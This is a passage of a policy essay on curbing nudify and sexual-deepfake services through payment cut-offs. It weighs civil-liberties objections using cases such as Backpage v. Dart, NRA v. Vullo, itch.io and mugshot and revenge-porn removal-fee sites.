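|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; the websites and apps through which people use the models |
| Distribution | Social media, messaging services and dedicated deepfake sites |
| Spread and discovery | Deepfake-making communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Platforms that host models and code; hosting, domain and sign-in services |
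| Monetisation | Payment processors |

Someone who runs a free model at home needs only a few of these: the model, a platform to download it from, and usually a community that can explain how to use it. He does not need an app store, an advertising platform or a payment processor. So the main places to look for measures that affect him are the model hosts and the guides.

Acting on one technology may not be enough to stop abuse. After Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls on X, the company limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Journalists then found that people could still use the same model free through Grok's website and app.

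Ding and colleagues also compared American laws with the map. Of 63 state laws from 44 states, only five explicitly addressed technology companies. Nearly all the others dealt with individuals who make, request or share the images. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, which concerns only distribution. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law against websites and apps that nudify images, but it does not cover the models behind them.

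The map helps find gaps, but it is not an enforcement plan because it does not rank the 11 technologies, estimate the cost of acting on each or identify who would coordinate the work. Search engines and model hosts also serve many people who have nothing to do with this abuse. Action by one company can sometimes be enough to close a site. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew, although research on such closures finds that users move elsewhere. Ding and colleagues ask for more study of the "ripple effects" of each measure.

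### The people who would not install a model

Those who favour cutting off the money can fairly reply that free tools require skill and equipment, while a nudify site requires a photograph and a few dollars. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can make a LoRA from 20 pictures in about 15 minutes, and they consider this widely accessible. But it takes 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which most home computers do not have, and the 15 minutes does not include setting up the software. Other open-weight models can undress a photograph without any training on the person in it, but the user still has to find one and set it up.

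The two groups also seem to be largely separate. *It Takes a Forum* found that 4chan users mentioned the most popular nudify model 1,049 times and Reddit users 18 times. On 4chan, the software labelled 6,098 posts as requests concerning celebrities and only 190 as requests concerning private people. Posts about private people may be harder for software to recognise, but the difference is very large.

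The paid services, or at least the easy ones, appear to do the most damage in schools. According to the same study, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using nudify tools on classmates since 2023, with at least 600 victims identified. A 14-year-old who can open a website on his phone is unlikely to rent a graphics processor and follow a guide on 4chan. If the website disappeared, many pupils would probably give up, and some would not have thought of it without an advertisement.

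This reply works only while free tools are hard to use. Guides on 4chan already explain how to train a LoRA on rented computers, so users don't need an expensive machine. With a general chatbot that will produce undressed images of people, they don't need skill either, and Grok accounted for about 13% of the mentions of models on 4chan. If people have a free and easy tool, closing the paid ones may achieve very little.

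### How to find out how many would switch

Suppose a nudify site closes. A share s of its users go to another seller and make as many images as before. A share f switch to free tools and make k times as many as before, because each extra image costs them almost nothing. The rest stop. The number of images afterwards, as a fraction of the number before, is s + k × f.

Suppose half the users find another seller and 5% learn to run a model and make ten times as many images as before. The number of images is then unchanged (0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1), although 45% of the users have stopped. The closure would look like a success in a study that counted only users and a failure in one that counted only images. The number of different people in the images could still have fallen sharply if those who stopped had each been targeting someone they knew, while those running their own models made pictures of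 the same few actresses.

Finding these shares requires following the same people before and after a closure. Forum posts do not allow this because more than 95% of the 4chan posts were anonymous, and estimates of visits to each website do not show whether a new visitor to one site used to visit another. The most direct source for s would be a closed seller's customer records, obtained through a court case and matched by banks or processors with later payments to other sellers. For f, researchers could use browsing records from a panel of volunteers, as market researchers do, and count how many former customers later visited model hosts and guides. Model hosts could also check whether downloads by new accounts rose after the closure.

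Measuring the effect would also require a comparison group, because interest in these tools rises and falls with the news. If a site blocked one country and stayed open in others, the others could serve as that group. Reports from schools and victims' helplines in the blocked and open countries could show whether fewer people were being targeted, which payment and download records cannot show.

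## The view that banks and platforms should not police speech

Some civil-liberties lawyers object even to payment cut-offs that work. A court must hear evidence before it closes a business, and the owner can respond and appeal. A bank can do much the same damage by ending a contract, without a judge or proof, and it might not tell the owner why. Payment cut-offs work equally well against criminal businesses and lawful ones that someone powerful dislikes. The digital-rights group EFF has argued in court that the financial institutions behind websites hold positions of "tremendous power" online.

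### Mugshot sites and newspapers

The objection dates back to the start of the campaign against pay-for-removal. In October 2013, after questions from The New York Times, MasterCard and PayPal said they would stop processing payments for mugshot sites. In the Digital Media Law Project's *Cash Cutoff for Mugshot Sites A Dangerous Idea*, the media lawyer Eric Robinson conceded that removing the sites' profit might be a good aim, but called the method dangerous.

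His argument draws on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1936 and 1983, that struck down state taxes on large newspapers. A government may not use taxes to silence a publisher. But it regulates payment companies closely, so those companies have reason to please officials. An official who wants to silence a website could ask its payment company to drop it. The site would lose its income just as it would under an unconstitutional tax, but a court would have no law to strike down.

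Newspapers had a more practical worry, because Google also lowered mugshot sites in its search ranking and many newspapers ran their own arrest galleries, which brought in readers and advertising at almost no cost. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Some news sites suffer from an online mugshot crackdown* (2013), Greg Rickabaugh, who published mugshot websites and did not charge for removal, had noticed a slight drop in traffic but did not know whether Google had caused it. He wished Google would target only "those that exploit people".

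This is weak evidence of harm. Matt Waite, a journalism professor who had helped build the Tampa Bay Times' mugshot site, thought newspapers had no good reason to let Google list these pages at all. The Times blocked search engines from its gallery and deleted each photo after 60 days. Still, banning payments for removal was more precise than changing Google's rankings. The ban did not affect newspapers, because they did not sell removals. A ranking change could affect them, because a newspaper's arrest gallery looks much like an extortionist's.

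### WikiLeaks

Robinson's main precedent was WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. After it posted American diplomatic papers in 2010 and the government objected, MasterCard, PayPal and Visa announced that they would not process donations to the site, although no court had ordered them to stop. MasterCard and Visa lifted the ban only in 2013, after a ruling by Iceland's Supreme Court.

By then WikiLeaks had gone more than two years without card donations. The companies had made the decision themselves, so WikiLeaks had no government order to challenge in an American court. A smaller publisher might have closed before a foreign court could help it.

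### A sheriff's letter

Backpage.com carried classified ads for flats, jobs and much else. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, blamed its adult section for sex trafficking. Efforts to pass a federal law against the site failed, so on 29 June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official letterhead. According to Reason, he told them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting customers buy Backpage ads with their cards, and wrote that his letter "compels" them to cut ties. Both companies complied, and WILMAP's *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County*, an entry in a Stanford database of cases about intermediaries, records that they refused payment for every kind of ad, including those unrelated to sex.

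Backpage sued the sheriff and won a temporary order, but the trial judge, Tharp, let it expire in August and refused a longer injunction in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*. According to Techdirt, he accepted that someone could read the letter as a threat, but saw no censorship because the sheriff had no legal authority over the card companies. HuffPost's *Judge Posner to Speech-Squelching Sheriff* reported that he also doubted the letter had frightened the companies.

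The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the trial judge on 30 November and ordered an injunction. Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, wrote for a unanimous panel that a sheriff may say what he thinks of Backpage but may not try to shut it down through "actual or threatened imposition of government power or sanction". Courthouse News quoted that phrase and the court's description of the card companies as "victims of government coercion". EFF explained that the court treated the campaign as a prior restraint, in which an official suppresses speech before any court has found it unlawful.

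The ruling was a clear win for the civil-liberties side, but it took five months and bound only Dart. Visa and MasterCard were not defendants and could still refuse Backpage for their own reasons.

### The line between persuading and coercing

The Supreme Court took up the same problem in NRA v. Vullo, decided on 30 May 2024. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers, had threatened the insurance market Lloyd's with penalties after a school shooting in Florida unless it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that such threats, if made, would violate the First Amendment. In a passage quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court wrote that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not threaten enforcement to punish its advocacy.

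The principle dates from 1963, when the court stopped a Rhode Island commission from pressuring distributors to drop books it found objectionable, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes officials who try to "convince" from officials who "coerce". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, welcomed both the ban on coercion and the freedom to persuade, arguing that a government must be able to try to persuade the public in order to govern.

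The justices were deciding only whether the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation, so they did not find that Vullo had made the threat. In July 2025 the appeals court ruled that she was immune from the suit anyway, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court left that ruling in place (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*). This immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had made the violation obvious. Vullo had argued that insurance is not itself expression. In its final brief, the NRA (2026) replied that, by this reasoning, a governor opposed to abortion could make insurers drop an abortion-rights group and still be immune.

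A merchant account is not a form of expression either, so an official who threatened a bank could make the same argument. That argument should be weaker now that officials have the 2024 ruling as a warning, and even if it succeeded, a court could order the official to stop.

### Forty-seven attorneys general write to Visa

Lower courts usually weigh four things when deciding whether an official's message is coercive: its wording, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of bad consequences, and the recipient's reaction. The Supreme Court considered much the same points in Vullo. On 22 August 2025, State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple to ask how the companies withdraw payment services from sellers of deepfake intimate images and the tools that make them, and to ask for a commitment to do more. The National Association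 of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025) reports 47 signatories.

| | Sheriff Dart, 2015 | Attorneys general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Cease and desist" | "Respectfully request", but also "must be more aggressive" |
| Power over the companies | No direct authority | Can enforce state law against them |
| Consequences mentioned | Federal money-laundering law | None |
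| Reaction | Both companies dropped Backpage | Five of six gave no immediate comment, according to Payments Dive |

On its own, the letter looks like persuasion, and it opens with a statement of respect for the companies' First Amendment rights. But the signatories described it very differently. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* presents it as a respectful request for information, while the Idaho Attorney General called it a demand. In the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), Wilson told the companies to stop helping predators profit or "face potential legal consequences". A card company could reasonably take that as a threat, even though it appeared in a press release.

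A threat violates the First Amendment only if the official uses it against protected speech. An attorney general may warn a company that he will enforce a valid law. A nudify seller who sued over the letter would therefore have to show that his service was protected speech. That would be much harder for him than it was for Backpage, because Backpage also ran ads for flats and jobs.

### Steam and itch.io

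The First Amendment limits governments, so none of these rulings helps a business when a private group asks payment companies to stop serving it. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, published a letter to six payment companies, including PayPal, Visa and Mastercard. The letter urged them to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that sold games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group claimed that two online game shops, Steam and itch.io, hosted hundreds of rape and incest games. 404 Media found that the group had relied on tags added by users, and the letter's co-signers did not answer when asked whether they had checked the claim.

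Four days after the letter, Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content". Itch.io, which sells mostly independent games, then removed all its adult games from its search and browse pages. Its founder apologised for the "sudden and disruptive" change, according to Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors*. People who already owned the games could still get them, GosuGamers (2025) reported. PC Gamer found that the review also covered non-pornographic games with subversive or suggestive themes. According to Inverse, developers would have to meet the payment processors' terms or face removal, but itch.io did not spell out those terms.

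It was hard to establish who had made the decision. Steam's owner, Valve, and itch.io both cited pressure from payment companies, while Mastercard said it allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants only to prevent unlawful ones. No court heard the matter, and by 28 July itch.io was looking for other processors. The developers lost sales because of rules they could not read, and they had no direct way to appeal to the payment companies because their contracts were with the shops.

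The itch.io case is the best evidence that cut-offs spread beyond their target. The letter objected to games on three themes, but itch.io chose to hide everything marked as adult, presumably because that was faster than reviewing each game while its income was at risk. A payment company's threat can therefore do wide damage even if its demand is narrow.

### Federal policy on refusing lawful customers

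In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", the refusal of financial services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. Two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), turned part of the order into a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Examiners may no longer criticise a bank over "reputation risk", the danger that the public will think less of it for reasons unrelated to its finances or operations (FDIC, 2026). They also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's views or protected speech, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular.

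The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that examiners cannot evade the rule by raising the same concern under another label. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

The rule binds only regulators, so a bank may still turn away a nudify site or a lawful adult shop. Examiners still check whether banks comply with laws against fraud and other crimes.

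The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further. On 26 March 2026 its chairman wrote to two card networks and two payment processors, none of them a bank, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In the letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) warned that refusing law-abiding customers over their political or religious views, or helping other institutions to do so, could be an unfair practice. It added that refusing a customer in a way that contradicts Visa's own terms of service could also lead to an investigation.

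Most recently, on 14 October 2026, the Comptroller's office reported that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have denied or limited service to people because of their beliefs or lawful businesses. Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets among the restricted sectors, and says the office is considering further rules for the largest banks. The office's preliminary findings in December 2025 also named adult entertainment, according to Native Finance's *OCC Flags Debanking Practices at Nine Large Banks*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised a crackdown, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether it has the authority.

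Payment companies therefore face pressure from the attorneys general to search for and remove nudify sellers, and warnings from federal agencies against refusing lawful customers. A company can satisfy both, because dropping a nudify site doesn't punish anyone's politics or religion. But the federal warnings make a broad ban on adult content riskier than a ban on undressing real people without their consent. They also give a company a reason to keep an app when it isn't sure what the app does.

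### How much of the objection applies to nudify tools

The cases above mostly involve speech that the law protects, or that no court had found unlawful. Unlike games about invented characters, nudify images show real people, and the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images without the consent of the person shown. Refusing to process payments for a nudify site therefore suppresses very little that a civil-liberties lawyer would want to defend.

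This reply has a gap, because a law against publishing an image does not necessarily cover selling the software that made it. Few state laws go beyond the people who make or share the images, so in many places a seller could claim that his business is lawful and that only some of his customers break the law. Payment companies can avoid much of this argument by writing their own rule, such as refusing any service that produces sexual images of identifiable real people without their consent. The rule would not cover fictional characters, performers who have agreed to the use of their image, or ordinary photo editors. Someone would still have to check what each service does, since a seller can tell users to get consent and never ask for proof.

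Even a good definition does not prevent mistakes. Suppose a processor has 100,000 merchants, of which 50 sell nudify tools, and it screens them with software that catches 90% of the nudify sellers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 45 nudify sellers and about 500 other businesses, so about 11 in 12 flagged merchants will be innocent. If the processor closes every flagged account, the civil-liberties objection applies in full, however narrow the rule is.

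A reviewer could clear most of those 500 merchants by trying each service with a photo of a consenting colleague. But a small merchant may bring the processor less in a year than the check costs, which makes it cheaper to close the account. A list of known nudify sites that someone has already tested avoids most of this problem, but it misses any site not on the list.

### Notice, published rules and appeal

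Published rules are the easiest safeguard to adopt. They let developers learn what to change, which itch.io's developers could not find out, and let outsiders see when a company goes beyond its own policy. The FTC's letter gives these rules some legal weight because it treats a refusal that contradicts the terms of service as a possible violation. The letter may also lead companies to write terms so vague that no refusal could contradict them.

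Requiring notice does more damage when the target really is harmful. CNN Money found at the time that mugshot sites could still take cards after MasterCard's announcement because their contracts required 30 days' notice. In 30 days, the invented nudify site in the earlier example would make another $60,000 in profit and have plenty of time to open a new account.

A processor could instead let sales continue and hold the money while it reviews the merchant. An honest merchant would then lose only some cash flow, but a nudify site would keep producing images during the review. Immediate suspension, with written reasons and a quick review afterwards, seems better when a tester has already confirmed that a service undresses people in images, while holding the money suits doubtful cases.

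An appeal helps innocent merchants more than it helps nudify sellers. The maker of an ordinary photo app can explain what it does and give a reviewer access. The owner of a nudify site would have to identify himself and show a reviewer his software, and most of these owners have paid to hide who they are. Businesses that lose sales should be able to appeal as well as the account holder, because otherwise people like the game developers would still have no one to appeal to.

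Appeals matter most for Mastercard's list of dropped merchants, because an honest merchant listed by mistake can lose far more than one account.

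## What became of pay-for-removal sites

Pay-for-removal continued after the 2013 card cut-off that free-speech lawyers objected to, although the cut-off is the main example for people who say the trade died when its money ran out. Some sites closed, and at least one company stopped charging. But Mugshots.com, one of the biggest, collected more than $2 million in removal fees after the card companies had promised to stop serving the trade, and some sites still seem to have been charging in 2026.

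### October 2013

That autumn David Segal of The New York Times was preparing an article on mugshot sites. He reported more than 80 of them, according to IRJCI (2013), a blog about rural journalism. Benton's *Mugged by a Mug Shot Online* summarises his finding that they charged from $30 to $400 or more to delete a photo. Segal asked Google why it ranked pages copied from police records so high when its stated aim was to favour original material, and he asked the card companies why they handled the payments.

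Google changed its ranking formula on 3 October, two days before the article came out. According to TNW's *Google has been taking action to demote mugshot sites* (2013), MasterCard was closing the sites' accounts, and PayPal, American Express and Discover said they would stop handling the payments, while Visa only asked merchant banks to investigate. A site that could still accept Visa could have kept selling to a large share of its customers.

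The lawyer Jeffrey Hamlin thought private companies might strike "the decisive blow" through these promises, because the First Amendment does not bind banks (Hamlin, *After Google Action, Those Who Dig for Dirt Must Dig a Little*, 2013).

Soon afterwards, Jean Dion checked both promises for Search Engine Journal's *Is the Mugshot Industry Really Dead & Buried?*. Two of the three mugshot sites Dion visited still had card logos on their home pages, but a logo doesn't prove that a payment would have gone through, and the banks may still have been working through their notice periods.

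Google's change clearly had some effect. Janese Trimaldi, a doctor who was arrested in 2011 and later had the charges dropped, used to find her mugshot on the first page of results for her name. It had since fallen to somewhere between the tenth and twelfth pages. But it still appeared on the first page when the word "mugshot" was added to the search, and Bing still showed it at the top. Another man from the Times article still had his photo at the top of Google. Dion's article ends by recommending the record-removal company Dion worked for, so Dion had a reason to stress how much of the problem remained.

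For Trimaldi, the demotion probably removed much of the harm and gave her less reason to pay. An employer looking up a job applicant searches for the name without adding "mugshot" and rarely reads as far as page ten. But the effect was uneven and seems to have worn off. In 2017 the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that mugshot sites could game the new formula, and the Texas student its reporters interviewed still had his photo among the top results for his name.

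By January 2014, any 30-day notice given in October had expired, and Discover, MasterCard and PayPal said they no longer allowed removal payments. But *Brushes with law live on, thanks to mug-shot websites* (2014), a Los Angeles Times report, found the sites still in business. Zim Rogers, who compared the experience to Whac-a-Mole, had spent about $2,000 getting one old photo off several of them, including $299 paid to JustMugshots.com, which he was now suing.

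### Mugshots.com after the cut-off

California's later prosecution of Mugshots.com produced the best evidence on how well the cut-off worked. According to Sophos' *Mugshots.com's alleged owners arrested for extortion* (2018), an affidavit in the case counted 5,703 people who had paid the site a total of about $2.5 million between January 2014 and January 2017. Marin County, whose district attorney's staff helped with the investigation, gives the total as more than $2 million. Those totals average about $350 to $440 a person and $55,000 to $70,000 a month, all collected after the card companies' announcements. The county's notice sorts payers by billing address, which suggests that many paid by card.

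The cut-off did not end Mugshots.com's business, but it may have shrunk it. The affidavit's figures start in January 2014, so they don't cover what the site earned before October 2013. If it had been earning $150,000 a month before then, the cut-off and the Google change together would have removed more than half its income.

California banned removal fees from the start of 2015, so the ban covered two of the three years. About 175 of the payers, or 3%, had Californian billing addresses, although about 12% of Americans live in California. The ban may have worked there even though Mugshots.com went on charging elsewhere. The site may also have held fewer Californian photos, or people there may have been less willing to pay.

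Mugshots.com had entries for nearly 30 million people in 2017, so only about one in 5,000 paid for removal in three years. The fee made no difference to whether everyone else's photos stayed up.

### Eighteen state laws

By 2017, 18 states had passed laws aimed at mugshot sites. They took several approaches, and each left a gap.

| What the law does | Examples | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bans removal fees | California, Illinois | A site can keep the photo up and earn money from advertising |
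| Requires free removal for people cleared of the charge | Georgia, Oregon | It does nothing for anyone with a conviction |
| Restricts who can obtain the photos | Utah, Georgia | Sites use old photos, or pictures taken when people enter prison |
| Requires sites to match official records | Texas | Someone has to enforce it |

Eumi Lee, a law professor, spent three years studying these laws for her article *Monetizing Shame* (2018). "They haven't worked," she told the Pew reporters. Sites had ignored the laws or quickly found ways around them. When a site did obey a ban on fees, people often had no way left to get a photo removed.

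Suppose a site's removal fee is $400, and a woman whose charges were dropped will lose a $3,000 job because her mugshot is on the site. Before the ban on removal fees, she could pay and be $2,600 better off, although the site should not have put her in that position. After the ban she can't pay, the site has no reason to delete the page, and she loses the job. The ban helps her only if the site closes for lack of fees or the law also makes it take the photo down. The lawyer for Mugshots.com called this a "cruel irony" of the Illinois law. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but supporters of the law described the same problem.

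Florida's mugshot law, in force since July 2018, bans removal fees and requires a site to remove a photo within ten days of a written request. If the site refuses, the person pictured can sue for a civil penalty and legal costs. New Jersey lets people sue for damages, and Legal Services of New Jersey's *New Law Prohibits Mugshot “Extortion” by Internet Publishers* explains that a court can add legal fees and punitive damages if the site broke the law wilfully or recklessly. These laws make much more sense than a bare ban on fees, but they still depend on somebody going to court.

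The lawmakers had different goals. Jerry Hill, the Californian senator who wrote his state's ban, wanted the sites to "go out of business because they can't make any money", according to a 2014 interview quoted in CBS News' *Mugshot Website Owners Face Extortion Charges*. Sponsors in several other states told Pew that they meant only to curb the fees and never expected the sites to close. Some of them had heard from people the laws had helped. The laws clearly failed to do what Hill wanted. They also failed to curb the fees at Mugshots.com, but may have done so at smaller sites that nobody investigated.

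When the Pew reporters asked Hill's office for evidence that his law worked, his staff found a site, Whogotarrested.org, that was still asking for a fee. Hill asked the state's attorney general to investigate. Georgia had passed two laws, but Mugshots.com claimed to hold 2.3 million records from the state, including those of people arrested after the second law took effect.

Lee concluded that the only reliable remedy was to stop police releasing the photographs at all, even to newspapers, which would cut off the sites' supply instead of their money. This has some precedent. Gajda's *Privacy Rights, Internet Mug Shots, and a Right to Be Forgotten* describes American courts around 1900 that protected booking photos as private, and federal mugshots have been mostly unavailable since 2016, when an appeals court ruled against the Detroit Free Press. But Hill opposed going that far, arguing that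 secret arrests would be worse than mugshot sites. In the Los Angeles Times report, Emily Grannis of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press similarly argued that lawmakers should punish people who misuse the records and leave public access alone.

### Suing the sites

Most of the 18 laws included a criminal penalty, but the Pew reporters found no clear sign that police had ever charged a site under one. In Texas, the attorney general's office had received 19 complaints about Mugshots.com and taken no legal action. The site had refused to delete one Texas student's photo unless he paid $300, even though his arrest had already been expunged. An aide to the senator who helped write the Texas law admitted that it had no good enforcement mechanism.

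That left private lawsuits. Illinois allows $1,000 in damages. Ignoring legal costs, a site that earns $400 from each removal loses money only if more than four in ten of the people who pay sue and win. The Pew reporters found about ten federal lawsuits across five states, and many of the plaintiffs had no lawyer. There may have been more in state courts, but far too few to make the fees unprofitable.

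An Ohio case shows what a successful suit could achieve. In December 2012 lawyers sued 14 mugshot publishers in Ohio, hoping to bring a class action. According to FindLaw, the likely cost of the litigation reduced the case to three plaintiffs. In the settlement a year later, those three had their photos removed for free and received a few thousand dollars. The hundreds of thousands of other Ohio mugshots stayed up. A lawyer for Citizens Information Associates, the company behind BustedMugshots.com, said its sites had already agreed to stop charging for removal, which is a bigger change than anything the plaintiffs won in the settlement.

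The other important suit was against Mugshots.com. Its lead plaintiffs were Peter Gabiola and Antonio Hammond, former Illinois prisoners, and Jimmy Thompson of Florida. Courthouse News reported that Thompson had spent eight days in jail in 2003 because police had arrested the wrong Jimmy Thompson. Gabiola said employers kept firing him because the site wrongly described him as still on parole, and that it wanted $15,000 to remove his information. His lawyer thought the errors were part of the business model, since people have more reason to pay when their page makes things look worse than they are.

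Mugshots.com argued that the First Amendment protected it because arrest records are public. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to the ABA Journal, she allowed claims under Illinois's ban on fees and Florida's law on unfair trade practices, but dismissed a racketeering claim. The ruling was important for victims because it meant that a state could ban the fee without banning the photo. But a class action against the site was still pending in April 2019, more than three years after Gabiola and the others filed theirs, and the site had kept collecting fees in the meantime.

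### Kevin Bollaert and the limits of Section 230

Prosecutors got further with the nude-picture sites. Users uploaded 10,170 photographs to Kevin Bollaert's UGotPosted between December 2012 and September 2013, and 21 victims testified against him, according to the ABA Journal. Bollaert needed few paying customers. *Owner of a “revenge porn” website sentenced to 18 years in prison* (Perl, 2015) gives the price of removal as $250 to $350, so the roughly $30,000 he collected amounts to between 85 and 120 payments.

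California's attorney general called the case the country's first prosecution of such a site's operator. Even after the judge reduced it, the sentence was severe for that income, so if any case was a strong deterrent, this one should have been. The judge reduced the time in custody because a local jail offered few chances for education or rehabilitation, not because he now thought the crime less serious.

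The evidence that Bollaert knew what was on his site was unusually strong. The California Court of Appeal noted that he approved every post himself, kept a spreadsheet of them, and had opened victims' Facebook pages 2,300 times. When an analyst in the attorney general's office tried to post photos of her cats, they never appeared.

His Section 230 defence failed because he had required users to identify the victim before posting. The court borrowed this reasoning from a 2008 decision about Roommate.com, a site that matched people looking for rooms with people letting them. Roommate.com made subscribers choose from fixed answers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Fair-housing groups said the questions were discriminatory. The federal appeals court held that a site helps to develop unlawful information when it requires users to provide it. Roommate.com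 kept its protection for an open text box where subscribers could write whatever they liked.

The required fields on Bollaert's site decided his case. His lawyers had asked for a jury instruction that a site can lose protection if its design requires users to post illegal content, and the jury evidently concluded that his site did this. If the fields had been optional, he would have been much harder to convict on this ground, and the prosecution would have had to rely on the separate finding that he intended to defraud people by hiding that he ran both websites.

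Some supporters of Section 230 thought the court had gone too far. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rejects Revenge Pornster's Appeal; Another Bad Section 230 Ruling* (2016) accepted that Bollaert was a "creep" but described the decision as one of several Californian rulings that were "chipping away" at the statute. The concern is that many lawful websites also have required fields. The court tried to limit the ruling's reach by pointing to the "unique set of facts" before it, and few ordinary sites do require a stranger's full name and Facebook link next to a nude picture.

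The prosecution probably did not close UGotPosted. Uploads stopped in September 2013, and the arrest warrant dates from December. According to the appeal court's account of the evidence, Bollaert took the site down because it was causing him stress and "ruining his life". He may have expected the investigation, but he may also have been tired of angry victims and bad publicity.

Taking the site down did not undo the harm. One victim's former boyfriend paid ChangeMyReputation.com, but her photographs then appeared on other websites. She made a second payment to have those removed.

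### Prosecuting the owners of Mugshots.com

In January 2014, legal experts told the Los Angeles Times that charging to remove an arrest photo was not extortion, because the sites published first and asked for nothing beforehand. Bollaert made a similar argument about nude pictures, and the courts rejected it. Mugshots.com worked the same way as his business. A person who wanted a photo removed had to pay a second site, Unpublisharrest.com, which had the same owners.

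In May 2018 California charged four men, Sahar Sarid, Thomas Keesee, Kishore Vidya Bhavnanie and David Usdan, with extortion, money laundering and identity theft over a site that took payment to remove people's photos. One victim had been arrested but never charged. When he refused to pay $399, a man from the site swore at him on the phone and told him his photo would stay up permanently. Another victim had served nine years before a court overturned his conviction. He paid $500 because he thought the photo was hurting his business.

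Identifying the owners took some work. According to Marks's *Mugshots.com Operators Arrested, Face Extradition to California*, the site was registered in the West Indies, its domain name in Belize, and its host in Australia. Investigators identified the men with search warrants for records held by companies including Google and Bank of America. A victim with a civil claim can't get a search warrant, which is one reason prosecutors succeeded where private lawyers had struggled. It also helped that all four men were in the United States, where police arrested two in Florida, one in Pennsylvania and one in Connecticut.

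The case ended in May 2025, seven years after the charges, with a plea deal that left Keesee, Sarid and Bhavnanie convicted of attempted extortion and identity theft. Because of the plea, no appeal court has had to decide in this case whether charging to remove a public record counts as extortion in the way that charging to remove a stolen nude photo does.

Marks reported in April 2019, 11 months after the arrests, that Mugshots.com was still active. Its owners could no longer safely demand fees, but an archive of 30 million pages is cheap to keep online and earns some advertising money without any work. The prosecution therefore did not help most of the people shown on the site.

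### What regulators did

Regulators can act faster than prosecutors because they don't have to prove a crime. On 7 October 2013, four days after Google changed its formula, Maryland's consumer protection division settled with Stanislav Komsky, who ran Joomsef.net. According to Hamlin, Komsky published traffic offences with additions that falsely suggested an arrest, and charged $40 to $90 for removal. He agreed to take the site down, return all the money and pay a $7,500 penalty. This was one of the clearest successes against pay-for-removal sites, but the case was easy because Komsky's site made false statements. A consumer regulator can act against those without deciding whether accurate arrest records may stay online.

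The FTC brought a case against Craig Brittain, who ran a nude-picture site called Is Anybody Down. According to the commission's complaint, the site ignored people who asked it to remove their pictures while it advertised two removal services, "Takedown Hammer" and "Takedown Lawyer". The services looked independent, but Brittain ran them himself. He settled in 2015, agreeing to destroy the images and never again publish intimate pictures without the subject's consent. The site had already closed in April 2013, so the settlement's value was in keeping Brittain from starting another.

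MyEx was a larger business, and this time the regulator shut it down. The site launched in 2013, published nude pictures of people beside their names, and charged victims $499 to $2,800 for removal. The FTC and Nevada sued its operators in January 2018. In June a federal court ordered the site to close permanently and the operators to pay more than $2 million.

MyEx stayed in business for nearly three years after a judge sent Bollaert to jail for running the same kind of site. Mugshots.com also kept collecting fees after that sentence. Its owners might have believed that public records made them safe, as the legal experts did in 2014, but the people behind MyEx had no such excuse. Bollaert's heavy sentence evidently did not frighten the others into stopping, perhaps because they thought nobody would find them.

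### Slander sites and the people who sell removal

Pay-for-removal also took a new form. In 2021, Aaron Krolik and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times investigated websites that let anyone anonymously accuse a named person of cheating, theft or worse. Krolik wrote an insulting post about himself as a test, and other sites copied it. Services advertised beside such posts offered to delete them for hundreds or thousands of dollars. The reporters found that some people who sold removals had ties to the sites that carried the accusations.

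This arrangement avoids most of what got Bollaert convicted. A user writes the accusation in an open text box, so the site can claim Section 230 protection. The person accused pays a reputation firm with a different name, and the fee looks like extortion only if someone proves that the firm and the site are connected. Payment companies would also have trouble spotting the arrangement, because many firms that help clients with their search results are ordinary service businesses, and this one would look the same.

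Google responded in June 2021 with a different kind of demotion. When someone reports a page attacking them on a site that charges for removal, Google now treats that person as a known victim and demotes similar pages in any search for their name. This is harder to evade than the 2013 change because it also applies to new websites. But the victim has to know about the scheme and report the first page. Google also lets people ask it to drop results from sites with exploitative removal practices, although the pages stay online and other search engines may still list them.

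Some of the older sites survived. Ripoff Report, a complaints site founded in 1998, is still online, even though an Australian judge found in 2023 that its owner profited from extortive practices.

The market in arrest records has grown in the meantime. Lageson, Webster and Sandoval (2021) describe the online spread of criminal records through public bodies and private companies as "ubiquitous, not to mention profitable". A site that carries mugshots can therefore earn money from sources other than removal fees.

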